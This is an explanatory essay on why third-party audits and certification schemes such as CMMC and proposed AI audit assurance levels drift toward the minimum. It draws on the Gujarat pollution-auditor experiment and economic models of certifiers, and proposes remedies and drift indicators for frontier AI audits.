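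| 2, sensitive information, some contracts | 110 | The company, every three years | About 4,000 (2%) |
| 2, sensitive information, most contracts | 110 | An accredited outside assessor, every three years | About 76,600 (35%) |
| 3, sensitive information that the most capable attackers want | 110, plus 24 more | The government, every three years | About 1,500 (1%) |

The department is introducing the scheme in phases. In the first, which began on 10 November 2025, new contracts mostly required self-assessments. Under the rule's timetable, the second phase began on 10 November 2026, and new Level 2 contracts now normally require outside assessment. Level 3 follows in November 2027, and the scheme should apply in full a year later.

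Nearly two thirds of the companies will still assess themselves. This is reasonable, because the buyer sets the level according to the information at risk, and most contractors never see anything sensitive. The weakness is that a self-assessment may be false. A company that knowingly reports a false one can face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. In September 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over allegations that included a score of 98 for a computing environment that the government called fictitious. Insiders reported both this case and MORSECORP's to the government, so a firm whose employees stay silent runs a much smaller risk of a claim.

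### Why it pays to stop at the minimum

Suppose an AI company pays for an AAL-2 audit while a rival buys an AAL-1 audit for about half the price. If customers see only the word "audited", both companies get the same benefit, so the first company will probably buy the cheaper audit the next year.

Companies can also choose an easier auditor. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argue that a firm will pick the most lenient certifier whose approval still convinces buyers. A lenient certifier is enough if buyers already think well of the product, while a firm with a weaker product needs a stricter one. By this reasoning, the AI companies with the best reputations have the least commercial need for a demanding audit. The model assumes that buyers know how lenient each certifier is. When they don't, even a firm with a weak product can convince them with a lenient certifier's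 approval.

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that a certifier may also earn more by revealing less about quality. Suppose product values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and buyers can't tell the products apart. There is only one certifier, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier approves everything, its certificate gives buyers no information about quality. But a certified product sells for the average value, $50, and every firm will pay almost that much for the certificate because its product would sell for nothing without one. If the certifier approves only the better half, certified products sell for $75 and the rest for $25. A certificate is still worth $50, but only half the firms can get one, so the certifier earns half as much.

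In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, while in Lerner and Tirole's, having several certifiers lets firms shop around. The difference matters for AI because several governments hope to create a market for audits. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers never lie and that buyers understand exactly what each certificate reveals. Without those conditions, having more auditors may just make it easier for a company to find a lenient one.

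A certificate that is easy to get can even attract untrustworthy firms more than trustworthy ones. Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), using automated safety tests that checked websites for problems such as spyware and spam. Among sites with the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites tested. The difference came from which sites sought the seal, not from any effect of the seal itself. A site that visitors have reason to distrust gains more from a seal than a famous shop does, and it could get this one without a serious check. Visitors were therefore wrong to treat the seal as a sign of safety, although most certified sites were fine and avoiding them all would have ruled out many good ones.

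### Auditors whom the factories could not choose

The best evidence on how to change auditors' behaviour comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

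The scheme already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The regulator certified the audit teams and recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. These safeguards had not worked. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

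The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

| | Ordinary audits | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
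| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The re-checks usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit, at the same spot and with the same methods. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories that were under the ordinary rules, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both systems.

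Under the ordinary rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously clean ones. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and auditors reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully about the factories that could not hire or dismiss them. Differences in honesty between auditors therefore cannot fully explain the change.

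Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With higher pay but no re-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and still take bribes. With re-checks but no random assignment, factories would still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still be valuable. And if auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old price, their fee would not have covered the cost of the readings. Evidence from outside the random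 comparison suggests that the reward for accuracy improved reporting further.

Results from one Indian state may not carry over to other industries. Someone can repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon with a standard instrument, while repeating a judgement about an AI company's safety culture could take months, and two honest auditors might disagree. But the conflict of interest is the same, and a favourable bias is even easier to hide in an AI audit because more of the audit depends on judgement.

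### What an easy first level is good for

Even if low levels attract lazy firms and lenient auditors, abolishing them would lose a large benefit, because simple checks often find serious faults. NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a leaflet from 2011, reports that 61% of the cryptographic modules submitted for testing had security flaws, which the vendors corrected during the process. NIST ran the programme and had an interest in praising it, but the figure came from the testing laboratories. It suggests that a buyer of an untested module would usually have got a faulty one.

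An easy level also brings in people and companies that would otherwise stay out. A programmer can publish L1 provenance with little effort, and a small defence supplier can meet 15 basic requirements without a security department. Once they have joined, any later increase in the minimum will apply to them.

Auditors also need to practice at AAL-1, because nobody can staff an AAL-2 audit with people who have never examined an AI company. If most audits in 2026 are at AAL-1, that mostly reflects what auditors can do.

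An easy level should require little of a company, but someone should still check that the company did it. Edelman found that sites with the BBBOnLine seal, a smaller privacy seal whose operator examined applicants more closely, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

### Which remedies work

Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. Since February 2017, FIPS 140 validations have lapsed after five years under NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*, and Common Criteria has archived certificates after the same period since June 2019. The effect can be large. In April 2026, hackidle's *NIST CMVP API* (2026), an unofficial copy of NIST's data, listed 1,084 active FIPS modules. By late November, after the certificates under the old version of the standard had expired, NIST listed 771. Going by the certificate numbers, NIST had issued about 360 new ones in between, so roughly 670 must have left the list.

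But an expiry date only forces a company to renew its certificate, and it can renew at the same level. Someone also has to enforce the date. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised. For AI, five years would be far too long. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

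A published timetable for raising the minimum addresses the level itself more directly. Under CMMC's phased schedule, contractors knew years ahead when outside assessment would begin, and assessors had time to hire staff. They will need those staff to assess 76,600 companies every three years, or about 25,500 a year. But legislators may postpone the date, as the EU did for its high-risk AI rules when the standards were late. A timetable for AI audits should therefore depend on something regulators can observe, such as the number of auditors who have completed an AAL-2 audit.

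Another idea is to forbid any drop in the level of evidence. pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier version of the same package had. Santos-Grueiro tested it on the 1,000 most popular packages, and it blocked 16, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a single security fix by hand. Only 17.5% of the packages in a census of attacks had any earlier evidence to compare with. The setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence. A similar rule for audits would forbid a company from having its next audit at a lower level than its last. It would bind only the companies that had gone beyond the minimum, and it might discourage others from trying a higher level even once.

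Labelling an audit with what the auditor did not check costs little and addresses the problem that buyers see only "certified". Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Auditors may not volunteer the missing information, for reasons Lizzeri models, so the rule has to require it. A useful label for an AAL-1 audit might read: "Three weeks of testing one model through an API. Not examined: internal models, training records, security of the weights." Labels help only people who read them, though, and the regulator in Gujarat ignored the detailed reports it had.

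Procurement rules can ensure that someone with money at stake reads the evidence. Federal agencies must buy validated cryptography, which is why vendors submit their modules to the laboratories. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. The evidence on software provenance suggests that if a contract demands a document and nobody at the agency opens it, suppliers will produce the cheapest document that satisfies the clause. The contract should therefore name the assurance level, and an official should have to record the report's findings before signing.

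The evidence is strongest for random re-checks and independent payment, but both need adapting for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of audits a year, while frontier AI may have about ten. If a regulator repeats two of those ten and only one of the ten is dishonest, there is an 80% chance of missing it. The regulator would do better to repeat part of every audit. If an audit contains 200 test results, ten of them false, and a second team repeats 40 at random, the chance that it misses all ten is only about 10%. This works for tests that can be rerun. For interviews and judgements, the second team could check whether the notes support the conclusion.

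Paying auditors from a central pool removes their fear of losing a client. That fear may be stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat, because an auditor with three clients loses a third of them when one leaves. But the pool has to pay auditors enough. Gujarat's fixed fee was almost twice the average market price, and the re-checks cost extra.

### Signs of drift in AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a US system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors neutrally. The proposal's four recommendations do not mention random re-checks, although the government oversight of auditors it calls for could include them. The proposal should include re-checks explicitly, because the parts of Gujarat's system depended closely on one another.

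The fee structure would also be opt-in. A company that expects a bad report could stay out and hire its own auditor, which the White House accord would allow. The clearinghouse would therefore need to offer companies a reward for joining, such as access to government contracts.

Companies can also fall below the lowest level by leaving a scheme. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says New York City's law on audits of hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audit reports that the law requires and found them for 18 of 391 employers. The others may still have complied, because employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools. A count of published audits alone would not show how many employers had published none.

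Some current practice goes beyond the lowest level. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a traditional audit of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly tests suit the speed at which agents change far better than a yearly report does.

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Whoever does this work could watch for drift with a few figures:

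- The share of audits at each level, counting the companies that had none. If nearly all are still at AAL-1 two years after auditors can routinely deliver AAL-2, the minimum has become the norm.
- The price of an audit compared with the cost of doing the work. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 or more, so one that sells for $100,000 needs an explanation. Automation could be an honest one.
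- How many results fall just on the safe side of a threshold. In Gujarat this was the clearest trace of false reporting in the reports themselves.
- How often a re-check contradicts the original result, for each auditor separately.
- How many companies change auditors within a year of an unfavourable report, and whether the new auditor's conclusion is better.
- The share of systems in use that have changed since the audit in a way that ends its validity.
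- How often a buyer or regulator refused or delayed something because of an audit.

The last figure is the easiest to forget. If it stays at zero for years, either every company is doing well or nobody is using the reports, and the re-checks should show which.
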